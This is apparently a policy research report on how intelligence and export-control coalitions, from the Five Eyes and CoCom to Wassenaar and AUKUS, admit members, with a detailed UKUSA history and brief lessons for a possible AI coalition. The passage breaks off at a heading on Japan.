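# How technology-sharing coalitions choose their members, from Five Eyes to AUKUS Pillar II, and what this suggests for an AI coalition

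## What a coalition shares and what membership means

A technology-sharing coalition is a group of states that share secrets, weapons technology or other controlled know-how with one another and keep it from everyone else. The United States and its allies have built such groups since 1946, first around intercepted communications and later around military equipment and semiconductors, and researchers now propose one for artificial intelligence. In each case, a government holds something that would strengthen its allies, or that they could help develop, but that would do serious damage in a rival's hands, so it has to decide which allies to let in.

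States are seldom simply in or out of a coalition. Many are in an outer ring, where they cooperate with the coalition regularly or project by project but lack the rights of full members. Others are in a stalled accession, where membership has been announced, offered or sought but has been neither completed nor formally refused.

### Sharing and denial

A technology coalition can be a sharing coalition, a denial coalition, or both. Members of a sharing coalition give one another secrets or technology. The best-known example is the Five Eyes, through which the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand exchange signals intelligence (intelligence from intercepted communications and other electronic signals). A recent example is AUKUS Pillar II, under which Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States develop advanced military technology. Members of a denial coalition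 agree not to supply certain goods to a target. CoCom, the Cold War committee in which Western governments coordinated controls on exports to the Soviet bloc, did this for more than four decades.

A sharing coalition has reason to stay small, because each new member is another place a secret can leak from, and one leak is enough to end the secrecy for every member.

Denying technology follows the opposite logic, since the target needs only one willing seller. In *Export Controls—International Coordination*, a study for the US Congress, Casey (2023) gives two reasons for coordinating controls with other countries: it stops the target from buying the same goods elsewhere, and it keeps a country's own exporters from losing business to competitors in countries with looser controls. By 1969 Congress was acting on the first reason, requiring the President to consider, before restricting a product,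 whether other countries could supply it. Current law, in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title, describes multilateral controls as "most effective" and states that unilateral ones are generally less effective where foreign sources are plentiful.

The number of major suppliers a denial coalition must include can be three or fifty, depending on the technology. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) warned that controls that made sense for limiting improvements to Soviet weapons might be both ineffective and unreasonably burdensome for chemical weapons, which involve many countries and much simpler, more widely available technology. A denial coalition can be small when few firms make the product, as with the 2023 understanding on chipmaking equipment between the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. Its size depends on the market rather than on trust, so it may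 have to include a supplier with which no member would share a secret.

### How risk grows with numbers

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose every member of a sharing coalition holds the same secret, and each independently has a 2% chance of a serious leak in any year. With *n* members, the chance that nobody leaks in a given year is 0.98ⁿ, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

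| Members | At least one leak in a year | At least one leak in ten years | Yearly chance added by one more member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 64% | 1.8 points |
| 14 | 25% | 94% | 1.5 points |
| 42 | 57% | over 99% | 0.9 points |

The sizes are those of the Five Eyes, the wider intelligence circle called the Fourteen Eyes, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, a broad export-control group with 42 participating states by the WTO's count. The percentages are illustrative. Nobody has measured a 2% leak rate in these groups, and Wassenaar's members coordinate export controls rather than pool their most sensitive secrets.

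Real members also differ in how likely they are to leak. If one of the five has a 10% chance of a leak each year and the other four have a 2% chance each, the chance of at least one leak rises from 10% to 17%. The careless member carries about as much risk as five careful ones, and it need not be a junior member. The Cipher Brief reports that allies have grown uneasy about leaks from the United States, whether accidental or political, and that one of Denmark's main intelligence services called the United States a potential security risk in 2025. Leaks are also correlated, because a single flaw in software that several members use could expose them all in the same week. This clustering makes the chance of at least one leak in a given year lower than the formula gives.

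Compartments reduce the risk more. If a coalition of 14 shows a particular secret to only three members, the yearly chance of losing that secret is about 6%, compared with 25% if all 14 see it. Compartments therefore let a large group keep sharing sensitive material, but they make membership worth less to some members than to others.

The largest omission from this calculation, which counts only leaks, is what members contribute. Byman (2025) credits the Five Eyes with better collection and analysis and a wider sharing of the burden. If the members value the secret at *L*, admitting a sixth member adds an expected loss of about 0.018 × *L* a year, so admission is worthwhile when the newcomer contributes more than that. Friendliness alone may not be enough, but a state with a unique listening post or laboratory may easily contribute that much. Members can also reduce the added risk by helping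 the candidate improve its security. CSIS's *Improving U.S. Intelligence Sharing with Allies and Partners*, which presents Byman's study, recommends that the United States help allies improve their security procedures and relax some of its own requirements.

### Four questions for every case

American officials have long used written tests that cover much the same factors as this calculation, though governments do not run the calculation itself. The fullest public version is the US Department of Defense's *Disclosure of Classified Military Information to Foreign Governments and International Organizations* (1992), a directive that required officials to satisfy all five of its criteria before giving a foreign government classified military information. The disclosure had to fit US foreign policy towards the recipient, and it had to fit US military objectives, so that losing the technology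 would not be an unreasonable risk. The recipient had to protect the information about as well as the United States did, the United States had to gain at least as much as it gave, and officials could release only what the purpose required. *Technology Transfer, Disclosure, Export Controls, and International Programs Security* (2024), a textbook from the Pentagon's Defense Security Cooperation University, still teaches US interest and adequate protection as the two things to consider before sharing any defence articles.

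Three of the four questions that follow come from these criteria, and the fourth arises only when more than one government owns the secret.

Coalitions consider what a candidate would contribute. The Department of Defense accepted several kinds of return: information, a technical advantage from a joint project, or simply a stronger ally. For intelligence, *Criteria for Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence*, guidance from the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies (ODNI), likewise counts "commensurate information or services" among the benefits that can justify disclosure. In a denial coalition, the candidate's contribution is instead the sales it can stop.

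Under the directive, officials judged a government's intent to protect secrets separately from its capability to do so. They judged intent partly by whether the government would sign a general security agreement, and capability by embassy assessments, CIA risk assessments, inspection reports and past experience. A recipient also had to clear its personnel, report any compromise promptly, admit visiting American security experts and pass nothing to a third country without written permission. Later arrangements often made the same demand by requiring comparable controls, meaning that a partner's export-control and secrecy laws must protect shared technology about as well as the sharing country's own laws do.

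Members need to ask separately how far a candidate's policy towards the target agrees with their own, because a state may guard its secrets perfectly and still disagree about whom to guard them from. A sharing coalition can tolerate some disagreement if the candidate keeps what it receives to itself. In a denial coalition, the bargain is the agreement to withhold technology from the target, so a supplier that intends to keep selling to it has nothing to offer.

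In a purely bilateral exchange, the owner of a secret decides alone whether to share it. A coalition may vote formally on admitting a newcomer, but its members can hold a veto even without a vote. The directive barred officials from disclosing information that a foreign government had supplied without that government's written consent, and from disclosing jointly produced information without the agreement of all parties. After years of joint work, much of what a newcomer would want to see may belong to several governments at once, and any of them could withhold it.

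A partner can fall short on one of these questions and still be given secrets. Senior Pentagon officials and an interagency committee could grant exceptions to the criteria, and a commander in actual or imminent hostilities could disclose material up to top secret to an allied force in the same fight. Byman finds that the United States and its allies widened their intelligence sharing after the attacks of September 2001 and again after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, which suggests that urgency can make up for a weak answer to another question. Walsh, a political scientist who wrote a book on intelligence sharing, finds that partners need little formal structure where their interests align and the intelligence is valuable, as between Washington and London in the Cold War. Where the value is low and the partner looks unreliable, as Paris did to Washington, they forgo the relationship.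 The harder cases are those in which a government badly wants what a partner has but does not trust it, as some observers say of the United States and Pakistan.

### The rules that draw the line

Four devices recur in the cases. Together, they put a political decision about membership into a form that officials and exporters can apply.

Releasability markings on a document show which foreigners may have it. The National Archives' *Limited Dissemination Controls* defines the main ones: NOFORN bars all foreign access, REL TO is followed by a list of the countries or organisations that may receive the information, and DISPLAY ONLY lets listed foreigners see it without keeping a copy. Under ODNI's *Intelligence Community Markings System Register and Manual* (2016), classifiers mark analytic products portion by portion, so a coalition member may be allowed to read one paragraph but not the next.

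The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) govern exports of American military technology. Stony Brook University's guidance for researchers explains that no article on the US munitions list may leave the country without a licence or an exemption. Under eCFR's *Technical data* section, the rules also cover information needed to design, develop or produce a controlled article. Showing such data to a foreign national inside the United States is a "deemed export", a term that Boston College's *Key Definitions* also applies to site visits and oral briefings.

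The foreign direct product rule extends the Commerce Department's export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses to some products made entirely in other countries. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, such a product can fall under US jurisdiction if it comes directly from specified American technology or software, or from a plant whose essential equipment comes directly from such technology or software. For a denial coalition, the rule partly substitutes for a missing member, because Washington can restrict a foreign company's sales without the agreement of that company's government.

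The Wassenaar Arrangement makes decisions by consensus, and the Arms Control Association points out that a single country can therefore stop any proposal. Under a consensus rule, any existing member can keep out a newcomer it distrusts, but once admitted, a newcomer can block decisions too.

### Four kinds of AI asset

An AI coalition would have at least four things to share, and the same membership need not suit them all. The first is the model itself, together with the knowledge of how to make it. Model weights, the numbers that a developer obtains by training a model and that anyone with enough computing power can then run, are closest to a classic secret because a thief needs to copy them only once. Training methods resemble the production know-how that the Department of Defense told its officials to withhold even when they sold the finished weapon. The second is chips, which are physical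 goods from a small number of suppliers, so a coalition has to consider how to deny them to outsiders as well as how to share them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) links denial to sharing by suggesting that allies might have to enter an agreement on chip controls before they could take part in a joint American-led project to build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The third is the use of a model without the model itself. Intelligence agencies distinguish disclosure, in which the foreign partner sees the material, from release, in which the partner keeps a copy. In these terms, a developer that answers an ally's queries from its own servers is disclosing and can later stop, while one that hands over the weights is releasing them and cannot take them back. The fourth is safety findings, such as a newly discovered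 way to make a model ignore its restrictions or a better method of testing for dangerous abilities, which may need to be shared most widely. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) considers cooperation even between rivals, though a finding that explains how to defeat a safeguard also helps attackers until someone fixes the flaw.

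## The UKUSA agreement: how two members became five, 1943–1956

The Five Eyes began as an agreement between the United States and the United Kingdom, and formally it remained a two-party agreement. The two governments signed it on 5 March 1946 as the BRUSA agreement, which they later renamed UKUSA. Canada, Australia and New Zealand did not sign it. They joined under a clause about the British Dominions, as the self-governing countries of the Commonwealth were then called, and each took a different route.

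Both governments kept the text secret for more than 60 years. In 2010 their signals intelligence agencies, the American National Security Agency (NSA) and Britain's Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), released papers that, according to the NSA, cover the years 1940 to 1956. The National Archives in London opened its *British-US Communication Intelligence Agreement* (1946) to readers on 25 June 2010. The released papers include minutes and drafts as well as finished texts, so they record some of the arguments behind the wording.

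### From wartime exchange to a peacetime agreement

British and American codebreakers worked together during the war without a single agreement covering all of them. According to the NSA's *UKUSA Agreement Release*, the US Army and the US Navy each built their own relationships with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The army and Britain put their arrangement, the original BRUSA, in writing in June 1943. The Black Vault, a website that republishes declassified records, lists one text dated 10 June on "special intelligence" and another dated 23 June on communication intelligence in general.

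In October 1945 Sir Edward Travis, the head of British codebreaking, went to Washington to propose that the exchange continue in peacetime. Minutes of the Army-Navy Communication Intelligence Board (1945), the American body that negotiated with him, record his case for a complete partnership. He argued that codebreaking does not divide neatly into branches, so limiting sharing in one branch weakens the work in the others. He accepted that each country might keep a few "domestic" problems to itself, but only if the other knew and agreed.

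The Americans wanted more freedom to withhold information, especially about methods. When Travis repeated on 1 November that collaboration should be total, Rear Admiral Joseph Redman, the board's chairman, told him that Britain could not expect this in every operation. That day, both sides approved a draft of the Army-Navy Communication Intelligence Board's *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Agreement* (1945), which resolved the disagreement by setting different rules for sharing results and methods.

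The parties would exchange the results of six kinds of work: intercepting messages, capturing or buying communications documents and equipment, traffic analysis (studying who communicates with whom rather than what they say), cryptanalysis, decrypting and translating texts, and gathering information about how foreign communications services were organised. Either party could exclude a particular task only if the other agreed. A party could withhold information about methods and techniques without the other's consent if its "special interests" required secrecy, but it had to notify the other and describe what it was withholding well enough to convey its significance.

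One American general proposed that notifying the other side should be enough to withhold results too. The meeting kept the rule that the other side had to agree, after an army colonel argued that it would push the two sides to resolve their differences. Neither partner could therefore hold back material secretly without breaking the agreement, although either could end the arrangement at any time by giving notice. The draft also barred both from passing intelligence to anyone who would exploit it commercially, unless the other consented. That clause addressed American worries that British companies would receive decrypted material through government channels.

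### Neither parties nor third parties

The Dominions were a harder problem, because London could not simply sign for them. Travis told the October meeting that the two sides should consider each Dominion separately. Canada had to be included to some extent, since leaving it out would embarrass everyone concerned, and Australia probably should be. Everyone present agreed that Dominions belonged within the agreement's scope if there was proper control over them.

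Two versions of the clause were under discussion on 1 November, according to the Army-Navy Communication Intelligence Board's minutes. One allowed the United States to make arrangements with any Dominion after hearing Britain's views, while the other required British approval for every Dominion except Canada. Harry Hinsley, a member of Travis's team, conceded that Britain did not have complete authority over Dominion agencies but said that it wanted a "preferred position" with them. Commodore Thomas Inglis of the US Navy preferred the looser version. Redman backed the stricter British version because his wartime experience with the Dominions had persuaded him that their signals intelligence work needed more control.

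The British version prevailed. Under the approved text, the Dominions were not parties to the agreement, but neither would they count as third parties. This wording had practical consequences:

- Neither signatory could reveal the agreement's existence to a third party. The Dominions could know of it.
- A third party could receive intelligence only if both signatories approved. London alone could approve a Dominion recipient, and either signatory could approve a Canadian one.
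- The exchange covered "foreign" communications, and the definition left out those of the United States and the whole Commonwealth. The parties were therefore not trading intelligence about the Dominions as they did about other countries, though the definition fell short of a promise never to spy on them.

In return, any Dominion agency that collaborated had to obey the agreement's rules on third parties, security and commercial use. Dominion representatives heard the terms, which London and Washington had written, at a Commonwealth conference in February and March 1946. A minute quoted in Lux Ex Umbra's *ATIpper #7* (2017), a post on a blog about Canadian signals intelligence, records that they learned of the terms only "in so far as they were affected", and accepted them. They also promised to follow joint security regulations that the two governments had not yet settled.

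### Canada: a separate agreement with Washington

Canada was the only Dominion with which the United States could deal directly, and American officials were uneasy about that. Brigadier General Preston Corderman warned that if either signatory could approve material for Canada, the Canadians might play the two off against each other. Travis added that several Canadian government departments were involved in signals intelligence and that control over it was then extremely unstable. Those at the meeting left existing arrangements with Canada in place until the lines of authority were clearer.

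According to CSE, Canada's signals intelligence agency, the negotiations that followed lasted three years, and Canada wanted an equal seat in the new alliance. They ended in an exchange of letters. G. G. Crean, who chaired the Canadian committee in charge of signals intelligence, proposed terms on 27 May 1949, and his American counterpart, Major General Charles Cabell, accepted them on 29 June. The two governments called the agreement CANUSA. According to a declassified account quoted by Lux Ex Umbra (2008), Canada got its way on the legal form and the United States on security procedures.

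CSE's *CANUSA Agreement* (1949), the text of Crean's letter, provides for a noticeably narrower exchange than UKUSA, though many of the clauses match. CSE describes CANUSA as an equal partnership, and Lux Ex Umbra (2017) reports an official description of it as "almost identical" to UKUSA. Under UKUSA, Britain and the United States exchanged all results unless they had agreed on an exception, and all methods unless one of them gave notice that it was withholding something. Under CANUSA, Canada and the United States exchanged translations on request, or when the producer thought the other would be interested, and intercepted traffic according to the work each centre had taken on. Each supplied the codebreaking methods that bore on the other's tasks, and they exchanged other methods only if both centres saw a benefit. Either side could refuse to release anything it considered prejudicial to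 its national interest.

The letter also defined third parties as everyone outside the United States and Canada, except London. Australia and New Zealand were therefore third parties between Washington and Ottawa, though not between Washington and London. The negotiators evidently did not have full mutual membership among all five in mind in 1949.

Canada's bargaining position depended on having its own signals intelligence organisation, but Canada still had to plan around its larger partners. The University of Toronto's *The Canadian-British SIGINT Communications Conference 1949-50 (London)* explains that because the allies divided the work, policy and budget decisions in London affected those in Ottawa, and vice versa.

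### Australia: cut off in 1948

Australia had accepted the same terms in 1946, but its access soon broke down over security. In 1947, Makin, the Australian ambassador in Washington, reported to Prime Minister Ben Chifley that a new American policy excluded Australia from US research and development information, though not necessarily from projects that counted as "combined" research.

Venona, the American programme that partly decrypted Soviet intelligence cables, exposed a more serious problem. In November 1947, according to the journalist Wilson (2009), American officials told MI5, the British security service, that a Soviet telegram had revealed a serious leak of classified British information. The probable source was Australia's Department of External Affairs. Prime Minister Clement Attlee sent the head of MI5, Sir Percy Sillitoe, to brief Chifley early in 1948, with instructions not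 to mention the decrypted cables.

This made the warning hard to believe. Australian officials checked their files and found none missing, and Chifley remained sceptical, according to Labour History Canberra's *Venona and the banning of the Communist Party of Australia* (2015). Britain then got American permission to tell him and two of his ministers about Venona. Labour History Canberra dates the American embargo on classified information for Australia to 20 May 1948. The embargo reached well beyond signals intelligence. The events leading up to it included British requests to share American information on guided missiles with Australia.

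The embargo put Britain in what Attlee called a "disagreeable dilemma", according to *Redacted NSA Cold War History Released*, a blog post about the NSA's internal history of the period. British and American knowledge had become so mixed that Britain could be sure of protecting American secrets only by withholding most British reports from Australia as well. It would have to choose between its defence relations with the United States and those with Australia. Years of pooling secrets had in effect given the United States a say over what Britain could tell a third country, even when Britain had written the report.

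Britain avoided the choice by helping Australia to reform. On 16 March 1949, Chifley established the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO), which was modelled on MI5 and set up with its help. The Australian magazine Overland argues that he acted reluctantly, under American and British pressure, and that ASIO's original purpose was to find the source of the leaks. According to an American record at the Truman Library, an Australian official then stressed in Washington that a judge without party affiliations led ASIO, and passed on MI5's assurance that Australian safeguards would equal Britain's once ASIO was operating. This is an early example of comparable controls, with an existing member vouching for the one under suspicion.

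Founding ASIO did not immediately restore Australia's access. According to the blog post's summary of the NSA history, full access resumed after five years because of ASIO's founding and the change of government from Chifley's Labor Party to Robert Menzies, who took office in December 1949.

### New Zealand: through Melbourne and London

The released papers contain no agreement like CANUSA for New Zealand, and no crisis like Australia's. New Zealand's place is clearest in an annexure to the revised agreement, printed with the London Signal Intelligence Board's *UKUSA Agreement* (1955). Its drafters contrasted the purely Canadian centre in Ottawa with the Defence Signals Branch in Melbourne, which belonged to the Australian Department of Defence but operated as a joint British, Australian and New Zealand organisation with an integrated staff. Australia and New Zealand agreed its tasks with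 London, and GCHQ controlled technical matters.

New Zealand could therefore contribute people and receive intelligence without building a complete agency or negotiating separately with the United States. The Americans dealt with the Melbourne centre and considered making their senior liaison officer there responsible for both countries. At this stage, New Zealand's standing depended less on a bilateral relationship with the United States than any other member's did. It came into question decades later, after New Zealand's nuclear ban of the 1980s.

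### The revision of 1955–56

By the mid-1950s much of the detail in the 1946 agreement was out of date, and the United States had created the NSA in 1952. On 1 May 1955 the two governments' signals intelligence boards agreed that the appendices needed a general revision. Representatives of the NSA and GCHQ later worked out new versions of the agreement and its policy appendices. According to a covering letter of 10 October 1956, these were "informally agreed", but the boards had not yet formally approved them. The agencies chose to change the old agreement as little as possible and to separate policy, which the boards would decide, from technical matters, which the agencies' directors could settle between themselves.

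The revision left the agreement with two parties. It kept the Dominions clause almost word for word, with "Commonwealth countries" in place of "Dominions". Appendix J specified that only Canada, Australia and New Zealand counted as collaborating Commonwealth countries "at this time". In 1945 Britain had sought to control the Commonwealth's access to the arrangement, but it now agreed to obtain Washington's views before starting signals intelligence arrangements with any other Commonwealth country.

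Appendix J also set the terms for the three countries' participation. Each had given London formal assurances that it would obey the agreement's rules. Each also had to accept the joint security regulations unequivocally and adhere to them to continue collaborating with Britain. Neither Britain nor the United States would normally pass the other's intelligence to the three without consent. The three received technical material only if the director of GCHQ or of the NSA judged it relevant to their tasks.

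The terms for Australia and New Zealand were generous but unequal. The NSA and the Melbourne centre would exchange all raw, technical and finished material on shared tasks, though each could withhold material at its discretion in special circumstances. But the NSA decided which of Melbourne's tasks counted as shared, and GCHQ had to notify the NSA before agreeing to any new or altered task for the centre. By contrast, Britain and the United States were to supply each other "continuously, currently, and without request".

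It is difficult to date the three countries' accession from these papers. In 2010 the NSA stated that the agreement was extended to Canada in 1948 and to Australia and New Zealand in 1956. But an undated copy of Appendix J refers to arrangements that London already had with all three. The Australian and New Zealand annexure also existed before the 1956 changes, which replaced one paragraph and renumbered some references. It cannot be much older, since it refers to the NSA throughout, and it probably records Australia's return to full exchange after the embargo.

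A Canadian government history mentions a five-party signals intelligence agreement of 1948, which other accounts date to June. Lux Ex Umbra suggests that it may have formalised the promises of 1946, but its terms remain unknown. If the June date is right, Australia joined the agreement within weeks of losing access to American secrets. Either the embargo left some signals intelligence work untouched or the agreement meant little for Australia at first, and the released papers do not show which.

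### Was it the "Anglosphere"?

A common explanation for the membership is that the five countries, often called the "Anglosphere", share a language and a culture. The outcome fits, since English is a main language in every full member. A common language must also have made it easier to exchange raw material daily and to run a centre with staff from three countries.

As a rule for choosing members, though, shared language and culture would admit too many countries. Ireland was English-speaking but stayed outside. South Africa was a Dominion in 1945 and a Commonwealth member in 1956, with English as one of its official languages, but Appendix J did not include it. India, Pakistan and Ceylon, which also used English in government, were absent too. Nor did a common culture protect Australia in 1948. The negotiators based the clause on a country's constitutional tie to Britain and did not mention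 language. They may have taken cultural affinity so much for granted that nobody thought to record it. The papers come almost entirely from American and British officials, with names and passages blacked out. They contain no application from a non-English-speaking country, so they don't show how the two governments would have answered one.

Geography explains Britain's value as a partner better than it explains who became a member, since a place could evidently host a listening post without being admitted. National Security UK (2010), a blog, notes that Commonwealth countries and British territories around the world allowed London to offer something unique despite GCHQ's smaller budget, citing the Hong Kong listening station, which was reportedly useful to the NSA during the Vietnam War. Hong Kong, however, was a colony with no seat of its own. At the October 1945 meeting, Travis said that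 certain places, whose names remain blacked out, would receive no high-grade decrypted intelligence in return for hosting intercept bases. Local military commanders would see only what had immediate tactical importance.

Wartime cooperation matches the membership more closely. According to the NSA, the US Army and Navy had built signals intelligence relationships with three Dominions, the same three that Appendix J names. But the NSA wrote that account long afterwards, knowing who the members were, so the match is weaker evidence than it looks. Familiarity also did not always produce trust, as Redman's call for tighter control over the Dominions shows.

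The best-documented influence on membership is the existing tie to Britain. It put the Dominions in a separate category before anyone had assessed their security, gave Britain the right to approve most American dealings with them, and brought New Zealand in with hardly any separate negotiation. It does not explain why only three Commonwealth countries qualified, which probably also reflects wartime cooperation. The effect of language is hard to test separately, because the three countries were English-speaking largely as a result of the same British ties.

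Security determined whether a country kept its access. All three had to accept the joint regulations, but only Australia is known to have lost access to American secrets and regained it, so the evidence that reform was a condition comes mainly from one case. And Australia founded ASIO less than a year before a government that Washington preferred took office. FAS, in a history of ASIO, stresses that Australia needed a security organisation because the major powers could not trust it with their secrets, while the NSA history partly credits the new government. Full exchange resumed only after both changes, so the Australian case cannot show whether better security would have been enough if Chifley had stayed in office.

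## Partners outside the Five Eyes: the Nine and Fourteen Eyes, Germany and Japan

No country has joined the Five Eyes since the 1950s, but the United States also exchanges signals intelligence with around 30 governments outside the group. It calls Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand second parties, and every other state with a cooperation arrangement a third party. France, Germany and Japan remain third parties, although France and Germany each discussed stronger terms with Washington between 2009 and 2014, and politicians in several countries have proposed Japan as a "sixth eye".

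### What second and third parties receive

Unlike a second party, a third party cannot presume that its partners will share. It makes a bilateral agreement with the NSA, and the two exchange liaison officers and, on agreed subjects, raw intercepts as well as finished reports. They must negotiate again to share anything on other subjects.

The NSA's *Third Party Relationships* (2014), an interview from the agency's internal newsletter dated September 2009, describes what the agency and its third-party partners exchanged. The partners contributed their geography, access to important targets' communications, regional expertise and languages. In return they wanted American technology and global reach, and the NSA gave them equipment, software and technical solutions. A formal relationship took considerable resources and needed the approval of the director of national intelligence, so the NSA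 often preferred to meet short-term needs through the CIA's local station chief.

The terms could improve over time. The official in the NSA interview said the agency might share advanced techniques with a proven partner willing to do something politically risky. Another official, quoted in The Intercept's *Snowden Archive*, urged colleagues to let third parties take over collection they could do well, which would free American resources for higher priorities. Outside a crisis, though, a relationship advanced only where American requirements overlapped with the partner's.

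The NSA's staff disagreed about how much to help these partners. *Third Party Nations*, a heavily censored article from the agency's internal journal, presents the argument as a dialogue between a "conservative" and a "liberal". It appears to date from the late 1980s, since it discusses the Soviet Union as a country that still exists. The conservative fears that help with codebreaking also teaches a partner to protect its own communications, and that the partner may not remain an ally. The liberal replies that such knowledge is spreading anyway, and that third parties have adopted tighter security rules whenever the United States made them a condition of an exchange.

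They also disagree about using signals intelligence as a diplomatic gift. The conservative warns that it usually leads to "escalating demands", so that a modest agreement becomes a significant transfer of technology within about five years. The liberal considers it parochial to rule out a gift that could improve American relations with an ally. *Third Party Nations* doesn't side with either, but proposes that outsiders audit the costs of each exchange.

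### Partners that are also targets

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, gave journalists a large collection of the agency's documents. They confirmed that third-party status did not protect a country from American spying. The Atlantic Council's *How the NSA Targets Germany and Europe*, which reproduces a Der Spiegel article, quotes an internal presentation: "We can, and often do, target the signals of most 3rd party foreign partners." Second parties, unlike third parties, were protected by a custom among the five, which Dennis Blair, a former director of national intelligence, described in 2013: "We do not spy on each other. We just ask." The custom covers governments more clearly than private citizens, since other Snowden documents show that the five agencies collected and shared data about one another's residents.

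A state can be both a partner and a target because agencies cooperate on particular subjects, while a government has interests in many. Common Dreams (2013), relaying Der Spiegel, reports that the NSA considered Germany its "most prolific partner" in Afghanistan, and that the head of the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, was eager for closer cooperation. Yet The Intercept (2014) reports that a 2009 document shows the NSA had entered Chancellor Angela Merkel in its database of individual targets. Working with Germany against Afghan insurgents did not give Washington access to Merkel's private views on American policy.

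The United States and its third-party partners spied on each other. In the NSA's *SIGINT Relationship Between the US and Israel*, an official calls the Israelis extraordinarily good partners but says they target the United States to learn its positions on the Middle East. An American intelligence assessment ranked Israel's service the third most aggressive against the United States. France, also a third party, was collecting intelligence on the US Department of Defense.

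Before 2013, secrecy protected these relationships from politics. The official in the 2009 interview said political upheavals rarely disrupted them, partly because few senior officials outside a partner's defence and intelligence services knew about them. Once the documents were public, governments had to defend cooperation that many of their ministers had not known about. The Dutch parliamentarian Pieter Omtzigt made this harder for European governments. His report for the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, *Mass surveillance* (2015), concluded that the American services had built their surveillance systems with partners inside some of the Council's member states.

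### The Nine Eyes and the Fourteen Eyes

Popular accounts often describe the Nine Eyes and the Fourteen Eyes as formal alliances surrounding the Five Eyes. Both names entered public discussion in November 2013, when the Guardian listed the members of each group, citing the Snowden documents.

| Name | Members besides the Five Eyes | Documented organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Nine Eyes | Denmark, France, the Netherlands, Norway | None clearly identified |
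| Fourteen Eyes | Those four, plus Belgium, Germany, Italy, Spain and Sweden | SIGINT Seniors Europe |

An "Eyes" label usually works as a releasability marking, so it does not prove that the countries it covers have signed a treaty together.

The Fourteen Eyes correspond to a real body, SIGINT Seniors Europe. The NSA's *SIGINT Partnership Agrees to Greater Sharing* (2010) describes it as a forum of signals intelligence agencies that first met in 1982, with nine members, to share information on the Soviet military. It grew to 14 members after the attacks of September 2001 and turned mainly to terrorism and the war in Afghanistan. The NSA's director chairs it, the heads of the agencies meet once a year, and an executive board runs its daily business. Specialist groups work on problems such as roadside bombs, and members exchange material over a computer network called SIGDASYS.

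At the 2010 meeting in Berlin, the agency heads agreed in principle to share more about bomb-making networks, suspected terrorists and piracy, and to form a group on defending computer networks. The NSA's director chaired the meeting, but the agency reminded staff in its newsletter that these agreements did not automatically become NSA policy, so it still decided what to release.

Much less is known about the Nine Eyes. A military research network was already using the label in 2008 for a group with somewhat different members. There is also no good reason to equate the Nine Eyes with the nine founders of SIGINT Seniors Europe, since the NSA's history of the forum does not name them.

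The Five Eyes kept their own interests within the European forum. The Intercept's *The Powerful Global Spy Alliance You Never Knew Existed* (2018) reports that in 2013 the NSA wanted a permanent building where analysts from the member agencies could work together. The British were "all in", but some other members kept objecting. The NSA preferred a site in Britain because it would have the most freedom there to adjust the operation to benefit the Five Eyes, and it worried that European human rights law might complicate a site on the continent.

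The NSA set up a similar forum for the Pacific in 2005, with South Korea, Singapore and Thailand joining the Five Eyes as founders. India accepted an invitation in 2008. After the Mumbai attacks that November, the NSA gave Indian agencies selected top-secret material. Some of it began leaking, at times almost daily by one American official's account. Warnings and meetings failed to stop the leaks, so the NSA shared less top-secret material with India but continued to work with it, according to The Intercept. Because India was in an outer ring, the NSA could respond to the leaks without expelling it.

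Other groupings are wider or more specialised. One covered 41 countries, including those in the coalition in Afghanistan. Another provided for "focused cooperation" on computer networks with 20 countries outside the Five Eyes, including Germany, Japan and South Korea but not France. How closely a country works with the Five Eyes therefore depends on the subject, which is hard to see when the alliances are pictured as concentric circles.

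### Germany and the no-spy talks

The first Snowden stories appeared in June 2013, a few months before a German federal election. On 12 August Ronald Pofalla, who ran Merkel's chancellery, announced that the United States had offered Germany a no-spy agreement. Some members of the US Congress, including Tim Ryan and Charles Dent, wanted to go further and bring Germany into the Five Eyes.

In October, Der Spiegel revealed that the NSA had been tapping Merkel's mobile phone. German officials pressed for binding assurances, but the talks had failed by the time Merkel visited Washington in May 2014. President Barack Obama said then that it was "not quite accurate" that his government had offered a no-spy agreement and withdrawn it, and that the United States had no blanket agreement of that kind with any country, including its closest partners. This is consistent with the released UKUSA papers,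 which contain no such promise.

In 2015 Süddeutsche Zeitung and two German public broadcasters reported on emails between Merkel's office and the White House in which American officials avoided promising an agreement. Pofalla may have presented a willingness to talk as an offer, or intelligence officials may have suggested more than the White House would approve. The published emails make it unlikely that the Americans made a firm commitment, but they don't show what officials said in person.

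Germany also got few answers. Its chief public prosecutor opened an investigation into the tapping of Merkel's phone, but not into the wider claims about surveillance of the German public. Der Spiegel's *New NSA Revelations* reports that the NSA had promised Berlin a package of documents to restore trust, but that the Americans then quietly dropped the matter.

### France and the problem of precedent

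France had reportedly come closer a few years earlier. According to the French magazine L'Obs, the United States proposed in 2009 that France join a group of "Six Eyes". President Nicolas Sarkozy asked for the same status as the other members, including a no-spy agreement. The NSA's director approved, but the CIA's director and Obama refused, and France declined to join on lesser terms. American press reports in 2010 linked the idea to Dennis Blair, then director of national intelligence, who left office that May. The account relies on unnamed officials, and neither government has published the text of any proposed agreement.

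France later expanded its cooperation without the exemption. Its foreign intelligence service, the DGSE, signed a memorandum on data exchange with the NSA in 2011. The Snowden documents also revealed an agreement, codenamed "Lustre", between France and the Five Eyes to exchange intercepted data. French agencies passed the NSA more than 70 million records of communications in one month starting in December 2012. Le Monde had first reported that the NSA collected these records by spying on the French, and the correction embarrassed the French government more than the American one.

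American officials reportedly said they refused Germany mainly to avoid setting a precedent. If Berlin received an exemption, other allies would ask for one, and Washington would have to explain each refusal. France would have had an obvious claim because it had already been turned down. With around 30 third parties, a series of exemptions could close off much of the world to American collection. The conservative in the NSA's internal debate had made a similar argument about technical help.

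The argument has a weakness. The Five Eyes' custom is already a precedent, and third parties have known of it for years without all demanding the same treatment. But American officials could defend that custom as exceptional because it grew out of a far deeper exchange than any third party had with the United States. An exemption granted to calm a scandal would have been harder to confine to Germany.

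### Japan's path towards a "sixth eye"

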